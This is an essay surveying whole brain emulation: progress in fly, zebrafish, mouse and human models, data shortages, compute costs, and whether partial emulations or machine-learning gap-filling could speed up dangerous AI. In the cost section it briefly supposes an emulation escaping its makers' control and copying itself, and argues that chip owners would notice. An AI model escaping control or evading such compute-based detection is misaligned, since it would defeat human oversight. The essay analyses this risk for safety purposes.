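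A second wave of demonstrations followed in September 2026, after the release of a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, and software engineers immediately connected it to the video game *Doom*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the source code behind such projects and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The person who made a fly play *Beat Saber*, a rhythm game, admitted that the system had overtrained on one song, failed on others and made little use of visual input.

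The map is a bigger advance than the games. Because it includes the nerve cord, modellers can now try to replace the ready-made walking controllers with the fly's own circuits. If a simulated fly built that way could walk, that would be much better evidence about the brain model.

### Fish, mice and people

Larval zebrafish are transparent, which lets researchers film activity across most of the brain. Teams from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish during nine tasks lasting about two hours in total. They then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and Asimov Press reports that they expected to finish its connectome in 2026. Modellers need recordings and connectomes from the same animal because together they show what a particular set of connections does. However, the film captures only about one frame a second, which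 is roughly a hundred times too slow for the fish's fastest neurons.

A few fish models cover most of the brain. Immer and colleagues, for example, trained a network on the same film to predict later frames, but their model uses no wiring diagram and has no body or behaviour. Other models cover much less, often a single reflex. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem, some 2.4% of the brain by volume, and built a very simple model of how the fish holds its gaze. Using the wiring of one fish, they correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position. Liu and colleagues modelled the reflex by which a fish holds its place in a current. Their model steered a swimming robot in real water using only vision, but each of its units represents a whole population of neurons.

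No one has a comparable model of a whole mouse. The largest mapped piece of mouse brain contains about 120,000 neurons. Modellers have built detailed models of particular regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

Models of the human brain can be much larger, but only because they rely on guesswork. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so the roughly five minutes of brain time it covered would have taken about ten hours. No one has a human connectome. By 2025, only 104 neurons in the largest mapped sample of human brain tissue had been fully checked. The team instead extrapolated the wiring from one researcher's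 MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has.

### The shortage of data

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* concludes that the main barrier to better models is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has. No one has yet finished emulating a worm, which suggests that computing power is not the obstacle. A gaming computer can now run enough simple model neurons for a fly, though a human brain would require a large data centre.

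A simple model neuron has at least hundreds of adjustable parameters, such as how quickly it recovers after firing. A connectome does not reveal their values, so researchers have to record living neurons. Even then, many different settings can reproduce the same recording. To tell which settings are right, researchers need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes.

Recording neural activity is hard even in a worm. Researchers can capture about half of its neurons if they hold it still, and less than a third if it can move, since it bends and twists faster than tracking software can follow. In mice, the best methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Schons estimates that a complete recording would have to sample every neuron 200 times a second. Compared with current mouse recordings, that would be 700 times as much data for a mouse and 860,000 times as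 much for a human.

The shortage will probably get worse as researchers move to larger brains. They can image a dead brain for years, but they can record from a living one only in brief sessions, and light doesn't penetrate far into it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect good maps of large brains long before good recordings. Modellers hope to work out the missing activity from structure and molecules, an approach Schons calls speculative, or to fill the gaps by training, which also needs a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 steps (some 15 to 20 seconds) ahead. They estimated that predicting 180 steps ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

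No one knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues count this among the field's central unsolved problems. More data would therefore not settle everything. The data shortage is also harder to fix, since researchers can't yet be sure what to collect.

The same shortage explains why most current models are frozen, meaning they have no lasting plasticity. A connectome records the brain at the moment of death and contains little information about how its synapses were changing. Activity recordings last minutes or hours, at most a hundredth of the animal's life, so they capture very little learning. No substantial dataset on plasticity exists for larval zebrafish. A real fly gets used to a repeated stimulus and remembers being rejected by a mate, but Shiu and colleagues' simulated fly can do neither. Even calling this model a "frozen emulation" is generous,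 because a frozen emulation would reproduce the brain's fast activity accurately, and no one has shown that any current model does so across a whole brain.

### What would it cost, and when?

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, within three to eight years. The Allen Institute gives the same range. But *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that much of the fly neuroscience community considered a fly upload likely to be decades away. The disagreement is partly about standards. In that essay, an upload must do everything one particular fly could do, indefinitely, whereas Schons means a well-validated model that combines data from many animals.

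His estimates for larger brains assume the small ones succeed first. In his optimistic case, a convincing mouse emulation would cost about one billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He warns that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more, which would delay a human emulation to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Eon Systems has spoken of emulating a mouse brain in two years, much sooner than even his optimistic estimate.

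The strongest reason for optimism is the falling price of connectomes. Reconstructing the first worm's wiring cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing errors. Schons now thinks one could be made in about five years for $100 million. He credits three advances: a method of swelling brain tissue so that its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and a Google program that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

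The human estimate looks less reliable. Extrapolating from mouse costs, Schons gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone, which is more than the tens of billions he allows for an entire human emulation. His optimistic case must therefore assume that scanning will become much cheaper still. He also doubts that AI will shorten the schedule dramatically, because much of the work is tissue handling, which is limited by the speed of the chemistry. The resulting emulation would probably be a generic human, because modellers would have to pool data from many people.

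### Nowhere near the valley

None of today's brain models is a generally capable agent. The most capable ones perform a few behaviours in a simple virtual world, and software outside the brain model sometimes provides most of the skill. The largest one has no meaningful behaviour. These models are too weak to show whether systems become less safe as they approach a complete emulation.

They do give some early evidence about the order in which the parts of a brain become available. Wiring has come first, followed by rough models of fast activity, while learning and the chemical systems underlying mood and motivation lag well behind. If that order holds in larger brains, the first partial emulations will be unable to learn and will lack many innate drives.

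## Could an incomplete emulation be capable enough to be dangerous?

The first human-scale emulations will probably be frozen, so a frozen emulation is a good test case for the agent threat, the risk that the emulation itself does harm. It would start with everything the original person knew when scanned. For a short while, it could use that knowledge much as the person would, for instance to answer a question or spot a mistake in a few lines of code.

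An emulation that omits learning would have trouble when it has to remember something new. Other omissions might do less damage. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that patients can keep their thought and speech after an injury or operation that destroys a lot of brain tissue.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is less optimistic about how much a mind can lose. He thinks a mind would sometimes more or less work after the deletion of a type of cell, a kind of circuit or a whole region, but that many such deletions would be crippling. Both views could be right, since surgeons avoid removing the tissue that patients most need.

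Benson-Tilsen may be overestimating the emulation when he guesses that a one-minute human would be about as useful as a modern language model. A language model can take in a long document at once, whereas a person reading at 250 words a minute would finish about one page. People could still do harm with a frozen emulation, as they can with language models. But it would add to the danger only if it could do something that existing AI cannot, and it is hard to say what that would be.

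### Combining many short lives

Incomplete emulations might be capable enough to be dangerous if they worked together. The commenter who introduced the term "t-humans" suggested using them to approximate HCH, a scheme from AI alignment research in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves. Each copy can pass parts of its question to further copies. No copy has to think for long, because the copies share their results as written answers.

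Benson-Tilsen asked whether the commenter would give even a 20% chance that some feasible version of this scheme, using 30-second humans, could save the world within five years. He also wondered what a 30-second human would offer that a modern AI, which can run for much longer, does not. They were discussing a beneficial use, but a team of copies that capable could presumably also be dangerous.

No one has tried this with emulations, so the answer depends on how well hard problems divide into very small pieces. Checking a long calculation divides well, but learning a new field does not, because a person has to build up concepts over weeks, and notes help only if the next copy can absorb them before its time runs out. A copy that runs for 30 seconds could read about 125 words, with no time left to think about them. Some teams of short-lived copies would surely be more capable than any single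 copy, but they seem unlikely to be able to do the original research that makes a human mind so powerful.

The scheme also uses a lot of copies. If the first copy consults ten others, each of those consults ten more, and each of those consults another ten, the question takes 1,111 one-minute runs. That is about 18.5 hours of human thought, much of it spent reading instructions.

### What would an emulation cost to run?

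The memo on emulation and the AI transition has the most detailed estimate. Its author says that the ideas are his and that he edited the main text extensively, but that the AI system Claude mostly wrote the appendices, which contain most of the calculation. Readers can easily check the arithmetic, but not all of the assumptions.

The memo starts from a model in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey. It divides each neuron into five compartments, updates everything 10,000 times a second and includes short-term plasticity but not long-term plasticity. Computing power is measured in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations per second:

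86 billion neurons × 3.45 × 10⁶ FLOP/s ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

170 trillion synapses × 8.0 × 10⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the total, which rounds to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on this kind of work. It is much faster at multiplying dense matrices, which AI models do constantly but brain simulations do not. At the slower rate, reaching the total would take about 209,000 chips. However, the chips would spend most of their time fetching data about synapses from memory, which raises the number needed to between 400,000 and 1,000,000.

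Three adjustments change the estimate:

- Adding long-term plasticity roughly doubles both the computation and the memory that each synapse requires.
- Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so over 99.9% of the synapse updates change nothing. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives could run the whole simulation 10 to 50 times more efficiently.
- Storing most numbers at half the usual precision doubles the speed of each chip and saves some memory.

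After these adjustments, the emulation needs between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and memory is now the limit. The chips have to store the state of every synapse, including idle ones, and an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. The memo's estimate is the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with a central figure of 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour.

That central figure of 20,000 is less secure than it looks because, as the appendix shows, it already assumes some pruning (deleting the weakest synapses). The main text describes pruning as a way to reduce the figure further. No one has tested whether a detailed brain simulation would still work after losing half or more of its synapses. The table below separates the cases. The row for a frozen emulation is not in the memo, but follows from its figure of 10 bytes per synapse when there is no long-term plasticity to store.

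| Emulation | Memory (petabytes) | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, all synapses kept | 1.7 | About 20,000 | About $40,000 |
| With plasticity, all synapses kept | 3.5 | About 40,000 | About $80,000 |
| With plasticity, moderate pruning | 2 | About 20,000 | About $40,000 |
| With plasticity, aggressive pruning | 1 | About 10,000 | About $20,000 |

Leaving out plasticity therefore saves about half the chips, which gives a project another reason to run a frozen emulation first.

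An emulation could not think vastly faster than a person either. Each simulation step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. Running at ten times human speed would allow only 10 microseconds per step, which is too short even without counting the time chips need to exchange data. The estimated practical limit is about five times human speed.

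An hour of emulated thought would cost $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times that speed, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The question that takes 1,111 one-minute runs would cost about $740,000 at human speed, or about $150,000 at the faster speed. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model.

These compute requirements are a real safeguard against the agent threat. According to a published forecast cited in the memo, the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Those chips could run about 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else, and 1% of them could run 20. An emulation that escaped its makers' control would need thousands of chips for each copy it made, and the chips' owners would probably notice.

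The safeguard might not last, because developers could train a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation (distillation). The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for the brain's cognitive work, which is several hundred times less than the adjusted figure for copying the brain. According to the memo, developers could probably distil the next few seconds of a person's behaviour without spending a huge amount relative to the cost of making the emulation. The memo expresses much less confidence about months or years of behaviour, because developers might have to run the original for that long to collect the training data. A frozen emulation has only a few minutes of useful behaviour to imitate, so it may also be the easiest kind to distil, though the distilled version would still be unable to learn.

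### Enlarging an animal's cortex

If cost rises in proportion to the number of neurons, a mouse emulation needs

20,000 × (70 million ÷ 86 billion) ≈ 16 chips

and costs about $33 an hour, which almost any laboratory could afford.

This estimate is crude. Synapses determine most of the cost, and a mouse neuron may not have the same number as a human one, which averages about 2,000 in these figures. The estimate also depends on the untested assumption about pruning. A laboratory might make the mouse model run faster by spreading it over ten times as many chips, so that each had a tenth of the neurons to update. That would still cost only about $330 an hour, though delays in sending data between chips would then limit the speed. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, many people could afford to run a mouse emulation once someone has made one.

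A mouse emulation is not itself a dangerous agent, but Benson-Tilsen's worry about animals is extraction, in which someone enlarges the mouse's cortex and trains it. He was answering a commenter who thought an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran, and that this was mostly true of animals up to chimpanzees. That did not reassure Benson-Tilsen. If an enlarged mouse cortex didn't work, he said, people could try a small primate next and then a chimpanzee. He found it hard to believe that no one could make an enlarged and trained chimpanzee cortex superhuman.

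The commenter replied that an AI that grew out of a chimpanzee would at least be much better aligned than one made by scaling up language models. That may be true of the chimpanzee itself, but a developer who extracts a piece of its cortex and trains it for some other purpose has no reason to keep whatever made the animal sociable.

Enlarging a cortex would be hard, however. A mouse's connectome shows only how that mouse's cortex is wired, which leaves open how to wire one a thousand times larger. Repeating a common circuit pattern would be a start, but someone would still have to decide how to connect the extra pieces. The developer would also need to know the rules of plasticity or else replace them with a standard training method. With standard training, the brain would contribute only the initial layout, and it's not obvious that this would work better than the layouts engineers already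 use. Finally, an animal's innate drives steer what its cortex learns, so a cortex on its own would need an artificial substitute for them.

A larger emulation would also be expensive. A mouse model scaled up a thousandfold would need about 16,000 chips instead of 16, nearly as many as a human emulation. At $40,000 an hour, giving a human-sized emulation 20 years of simulated experience would cost about $7 billion. Running it at five times human speed would reduce this to about $1.4 billion and four years. A large AI company could afford that, since the industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars, but success might take many attempts. Someone who wanted a profitable product would have a strong incentive to identify and drop unnecessary biological details.

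Using a primate instead of a mouse would make success more likely, because the brain would need less enlargement. But a project that can emulate a chimpanzee may not be far from emulating a human. Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore more convincing for primates, but they would also leave less time to use this approach before human emulation becomes possible.

### Copying the cortex or understanding it

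Steven Byrnes also worries about the cortex, but he thinks the danger is that people will understand its learning algorithm well enough to run something similar on a computer. He cares much less about what an animal or person already knows than about how they figure out something new. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so he would not be concerned about a low-fidelity emulation unless it could also work out things no one had worked out before.

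A frozen emulation largely fails this test. It might combine facts in a new way within its minute or two, but it could not build on the result. Byrnes also doubts that a snapshot of a cortex would explain much about learning.

His comparison with simulating the transistors of *Pong* is about cost, and the figures for emulation only partly support it. They suggest that a detailed model of every neuron could run at human speed or somewhat faster, but would be ruinously expensive.

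An AI built from a theory of how the cortex learns could need far less computing power than an emulation. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming chip from January 2023 could run an AI with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann, after developers had spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. He calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound, which is at least 3,000 times less than the adjusted estimate for an emulation. A commenter objected that a gaming chip reaches that speed only on dense matrix multiplication, while the brain's operations are sparse, meaning that most connections are idle at any moment. This is a serious objection, and the same problem slows H100s when they simulate brains. But even if Byrnes's estimate is 100 times too low, the AI would need about a hundred gaming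 chips, whereas an emulation needs tens of thousands of much more expensive chips.

It is less clear that anyone could find the algorithm by studying a copy. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested a version of this question on the processor from a classic games console. Engineers had already mapped the chip's 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs and simulated every one accurately enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording then applied neuroscientists' methods to the simulated chip. According to Neuroscience News' *Classic Video Game System Used to Improve Understanding of Brain*, the methods revealed interesting structure but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording suggested that current methods might fail to explain a brain however much data researchers collected.

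People can therefore copy a machine from its wiring without understanding it, at least with these methods. The commenter who argued with Benson-Tilsen about mice made a similar point about AI, that researchers can read every activation inside a language model and still have no theory of intelligence. Both examples suggest that an emulation would not immediately reveal the brain's learning algorithm. They are weaker evidence against Benson-Tilsen than against Byrnes, because someone can train a piece of cortex without understanding it. If the cortex repeats the same circuit many times, it might also be easier to analyse than a processor whose parts do very different jobs.

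### Flourish

Flourish, the company that Benson-Tilsen cites, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which relays a June 2026 report by Wired. Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and Alphabet's venture capital arm, GV, also invested. Thomas Reardon, a co-founder, created Internet Explorer and later earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Columbia University, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*.

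Flourish says it aims to make AI use much less power. It says that a data-centre graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and it hopes to cut this by more than a factor of ten. At the current ratio, an emulation on 20,000 chips would use about 600,000 times as much energy as a brain. Flourish therefore has much more reason to look for principles it can simplify than to run a faithful copy.

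Even so, Flourish's plans resemble the early stages of an emulation project. SiliconANGLE reports that the company will equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small structures that may play a key part in how the cortex processes information. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to offer a model for consumer devices that can learn continuously, and it is working on a memory system that would reduce the training data a model needs. People learn continuously and from relatively little data, so one would expect a developer to look for these abilities in the brain. If Flourish found them there, it could sell models that have them without ever making anything that resembled a person.

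Some supporters of emulation want this kind of transfer. Max Schons wrote in an Asimov Press essay that he sees brain emulations as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". Flourish's funding is good evidence that a company would use whatever an emulation project discovered. It's much weaker evidence that there is anything valuable to discover, since investors in a new company know it may well fail.

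### Has neuroscience helped AI?

Neuroscience has so far had a poor record of contributing to AI. Neural networks took their basic idea from biology, but the memo on emulation and the AI transition lists several well-known examples of later influence that look doubtful on inspection. One is temporal-difference learning, in which a program improves its predictions of reward by comparing each prediction with the next. Richard Sutton developed the method from behavioural psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found a similar pattern in the brain's dopamine signals nearly a decade later, in 1997.

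The best example is probably the convolutional network, a design for recognising images that drew on studies of vision. But it applies the same connection strengths across the whole image, which isn't biologically plausible. The memo cites Samuel Gershman's argument that in the standard examples, ideas have mostly passed from AI to neuroscience. Many recent improvements, such as better ways of choosing training data and deciding how large to make a model, have no connection with the brain.

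From this record, the memo estimates that neuroscience deserves about 20% of the credit for breakthroughs over the history of AI, counting generously, about 5% over the past 15 years, and almost none over the past five. It puts the future contribution at 3% on average, with zero the most likely value. It calculates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

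The reasoning behind that last figure is weak. This part of the memo comes from an appendix that Claude mostly wrote, and it puts annual spending on the relevant neuroscience at $2–4 billion in one place and $1–2 billion in another. It also argues that neuroscience can't be very useful, because if it were, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not spending more on it. Companies do make such mistakes, especially about research that takes decades to produce returns, as the memo partly concedes.

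A more important problem is that the estimate averages over ordinary research, most of which never comes close to an emulation, while Benson-Tilsen's claim is about a project that does. The memo allows for this with a second model, which assumes a 20% chance each decade that neuroscience will reveal something fundamental and speed up AI by five years. The expected speedup is then one year per decade, or 10%, about three times the average estimate. If that model is right, almost all of the danger would come from an unlikely discovery, and a poor record over the past 15 years would be weak evidence about what happens if someone makes it.

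### Do AI companies need the brain?

The commenter who debated Benson-Tilsen also argued that the issue was moot, because AI companies were having "zero problems" improving their systems without brain data. In the commenter's view, the companies would build superintelligence anyway unless governments banned AI research, in which case the companies could not use what emulation projects discovered.

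One of Benson-Tilsen's two replies was that a ban would never be complete. Governments can watch large data centres, but they can't easily stop people from thinking about algorithms or testing them on small computers. He hopes social disapproval would discourage such work, and fears that it would continue as emulation research. This answers only half of the commenter's argument, because it gives little reason to worry about emulation research while AI companies remain unrestricted.

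He also replied, persuasively, that people who want to use emulations to protect the world from AI must believe a human brain can still do something important that AI can't, or the emulation would arrive too weak to help. If they are right, someone will put that ability into a computer for the first time shortly before the project succeeds, and AI developers will want it. The commenter agreed that a human brain would have a decisive advantage over current AI but doubted that scanning and emulating one would reveal any new algorithms.

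The dilemma is less of a problem for people who want emulations for other reasons. Another commenter was mainly interested in reviving people whose brains had been preserved, and expected this to happen only after AI had brought its most serious changes. By then, AI companies might no longer need anything from the brain.

Much therefore depends on when AGI arrives. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is more likely than not over 20 years away, though he assumes no one agrees with him. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while even optimistic forecasts put human emulation in the 2040s. If the memo is right, AI companies will build systems that surpass the brain before emulation researchers have much to offer them, unless a long pause in AI development gives the researchers time to catch up.

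## What happens when machine learning fills the gaps in an emulation?

Anyone who builds a human brain emulation will have to fill in much of it without measuring it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole human brain cell by cell will probably never be feasible, for physical and ethical reasons. A scan of the dead brain can't replace such recordings, because it shows how neurons connect but not how they behave.

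Their preferred remedy is to learn how structure predicts function in small animals, whose brains researchers can both map and record, and then apply the result to larger brains. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects that their main example of reading function from structure recovers only one electrical property and none of a neuron's slower changes. He suspects that they expect machine learning to supply the rest. The survey gives this idea only faint support, saying that "black-box" models with few biological assumptions might work in small animals whose brains are all much alike.

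### How gap-filling works

Modellers start by fixing whatever they have measured, which is usually the wiring. They write equations for the neurons and synapses, leaving an adjustable number wherever a measurement is missing. They then choose a training signal, a score for how well the model is doing. A computer works out how a small change in each number would affect the score, changes them all slightly in the right direction, and repeats this many times. In symbols, the aim is to find

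θ* = the value of θ that minimises L(W, θ)

W is the wiring, θ is the set of unknown numbers, and L is the error on the training signal. Training leaves W fixed, so all of the improvement comes from changes to θ.

Of the three main signals, recordings reveal the most about what happens inside the brain. Behaviour reveals only the combined result of everything the neurons do, and task performance reveals only whether that result was any good.

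Finally, the modellers test the model on data that they kept out of training. The test is easy when these data are of the same kind as the training data, and harder when the model must predict the effect of interfering with the brain. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues fitted networks to recordings from mice, then tested them on experiments that used light to switch neurons on or off. Networks with some realistic biological features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, predicted the effects better than standard ones. Another demanding test is the "inception loop" in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. Researchers recorded a mouse's neurons while it viewed 5,100 photographs, trained a model on the recordings, used the model to design new images, and recorded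 the same neurons while the mouse viewed those images.

### Training on a task

Task performance is the least informative signal, but it can work surprisingly well when the wiring is known. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the circuits with which a fruit fly detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They set the strength of each connection by a simple rule:

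strength = sign × number of synapses × strength of one synapse

Electron microscope maps gave the number of synapses, and gene expression data gave the sign, which is positive if the connection excites the receiving neuron and negative if it inhibits it. Only the last term was unknown, and the team assumed it was the same for every connection between a given pair of cell types. They also assumed that all neurons of one type shared the same resting voltage and speed of response. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without a connectome.

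The team trained the model to estimate how things move across the visual field in video clips. A small extra network produced the estimate from the activity of the model neurons. It received activity from only one instant at a time, so it had to rely on the fly circuit to detect motion. The team trained 50 versions, which ended up with different parameters, and used no recordings from real flies in training. They then compared the models with the results of 26 earlier studies.

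For 32 of the cell types, biologists already knew whether the cell responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The median prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the model that did best on the task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect motion in particular directions.

Both the wiring and the training mattered. Models with the right wiring but random parameters predicted the preference for light or dark well, but not the preferred direction of motion. Trained models predicted neural activity poorly when they had only a summary of which cell types connect to each other. *FlyHack* (2026), a stress test of the fly model, compares it with quite different networks. The wiring's contribution is harder to judge from these comparisons because the networks also differ in other ways, including their training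 schedules and how their neurons share parameters.

The 50 models differed in how they simulated a neuron type called T4c, which responds to upward motion in real flies. It did the same in one group of models, but it preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so models that had the direction backwards were only about 0.4% worse than models that had it right. This is presumably because the extra network was trained alongside the circuit and could learn to interpret a reversed signal.

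The difference between the groups is basic for anyone who wants a faithful copy of a fly, but it barely shows in the task score. It would matter little to someone who wanted only a good motion detector.

### Training on behaviour

Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, trained a model on fly behaviour. They genetically silenced each of 23 types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and recorded how each male chased and sang to a female. Their model takes in roughly the last 300 milliseconds of what the male saw and predicts his movements and song. Its middle layer has one unit for each of the 23 types. When the training data came from a fly with a silenced type, the researchers set the matching unit to zero.

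Biology fixes very little of this model. It includes no connectome, and ordinary machine learning networks handle everything before and after the 23 units. It predicted behaviour reliably, even for flies with silenced neurons. The team then recorded from five of the neuron types in flies watching naturalistic scenes of a female. The model accounted for only about 35% of the variation in the neurons' responses, after correcting for noise. This rose to about 65% when the team used some of the recordings to match the units to the neurons. Some of the mismatch may be due to the flies' state of mind, since they were courting in the behavioural experiment but had their heads clamped during the recordings.

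Networks of the same design did worse when trained without the zeroing step, so the silencing experiments helped tie the units to real neurons. In simulations, this worked only for neurons whose loss changed the animal's behaviour. No ethical project could silence one cell type after another in healthy people, so a human emulation trained on behaviour would have to do without this evidence. Salatiello and Giese (2019), in *Learning of generative neural network models for EMG data*, describe the usual outcome in models of movement, where a network trained only to produce the right outputs from the right inputs can succeed even though its internal activity differs greatly from that of real neurons.

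### Training on recordings

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. They trained the central part, or core, of a network on more than 900 minutes of data from eight of the mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice.

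Pooling the data reduced the amount of recording needed from each new mouse. Models built on the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of recording to reach an accuracy of 0.65, while models trained on one mouse alone needed over an hour. On this scale, 1 is the best any model could do given the noise. The shared core also improved predictions for kinds of image that were not in the training data, such as flashing dots and drifting stripes. For neurons that respond strongly to lines at a particular angle, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within about 4° of the real one.

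By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, however, this is a simulation, not an emulation. Its core is made of standard machine learning components instead of mouse neurons joined by mouse wiring. It also covers only parts of the visual system, in animals that were watching passively.

The method suggests that a project with very few recordings from the person it wants to emulate could take most of the model from other people, or even from animals, and fit the rest to that person. The gaps would then contain what those brains had in common. That might be good enough for vision, where people are much alike, but it would be a poor way to recover what makes someone unusual.

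### Different parameters, same output

Many sets of parameters may produce the right output, a problem called degeneracy. Training would eventually find the correct set if no other set worked, but otherwise it may find a wrong one. For example, suppose a neuron's response depends on its excitability multiplied by the strength of its input. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the response unchanged, so researchers cannot tell from any recording of that response which values are correct.

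The best-known demonstration is *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004). They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric network, a circuit that produces a rhythm in the gut of crabs and lobsters. Versions with very different synapses and neurons produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reported that in a set of similar circuits that all fired in the same order, seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of their permitted values.

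*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* suggests that real animals may vary in the same way. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned that conclusion in *Models wagging the dog*, in light of their own experiments and models. Gap-filling is a problem either way, because even if every lobster had identical parameters, a modeller who saw only the rhythm could not tell which of many candidate parameter sets the lobsters used.

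Knowing the wiring does not necessarily solve this. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* shows theoretically that a connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task. It uses a "teacher" network to represent the real brain and a "student" network to represent the model. The two have the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, and the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's activity.

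Lappalainen and colleagues ran a simulation that helps reconcile this with the success of the fly model. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, kept the wiring, discarded the other parameters, and tried to recover the original activity by training on the same task. When each neuron connected to 10% of its possible partners, the correlation between recovered and original activity was 0.85. At 80%, it was 0.38. Sparse wiring leaves fewer ways to perform the task. When the team also supplied rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

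This is fairly good news for emulation, because each neuron in a human brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. A few recordings can also help. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work showing that data from a small subset of neurons can determine which possible solution is right. Among the fly models, for example, choosing only those in which T4c prefers upward motion also picks out the ones with the correct responses in two other neuron types, Mi4 and Mi9.

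But these results come from networks whose task the researchers already knew and whose equations had the right general form, so they provide little evidence about whether training could discover an unknown plasticity rule. The memo on emulation and the AI transition is very sceptical about inferring such rules from coarse brain measurements, because these average over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules would produce the same average.

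Two degenerate models can also behave alike in one situation and differently in another. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that interfering with seemingly identical circuits, for example by injecting current, can expose differences that do not appear in their normal output. A model may therefore pass every test under familiar conditions and still mispredict what the brain would do in new ones.

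### Does training add ability faster than humanness?

Benson-Tilsen argues that filling the gaps with machine learning makes an emulation more capable but little or no more human. He says it is much easier to find some algorithm that works than to find the one people use, and easier to train a system to be useful than to train it to be humanlike or good. A system can be trained to imitate people, but he cites language models as evidence that decent imitation comes long before anything that works like a person inside.

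If he is right, a project that resorts to machine learning weakens its case for safety, because that case covers only the components that engineers copy from a human brain. The project would also have built what he calls a pipeline from partial emulation to AI capabilities. This pipeline would turn an incomplete emulation of a human brain into something more competent and less human, and AI developers would see that the method works.

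The fly experiments only partly support Benson-Tilsen's claim. Among the 50 models, those that did better at the task tended to have more realistic direction detectors, with a correlation of 0.60. Training for ability therefore made the models more like flies rather than less, so the claim can't be a general law.

But the conditions in that experiment were unusually favourable. The model had about one free parameter for every 2,000 connections, and everything else came from the fly or from simplifying assumptions. The researchers also trained it on a task the real circuit performs. When a larger share of a model is free, training can arrive at more solutions that the brain doesn't use. Training will also push a model towards its assigned task even if the brain does something else.

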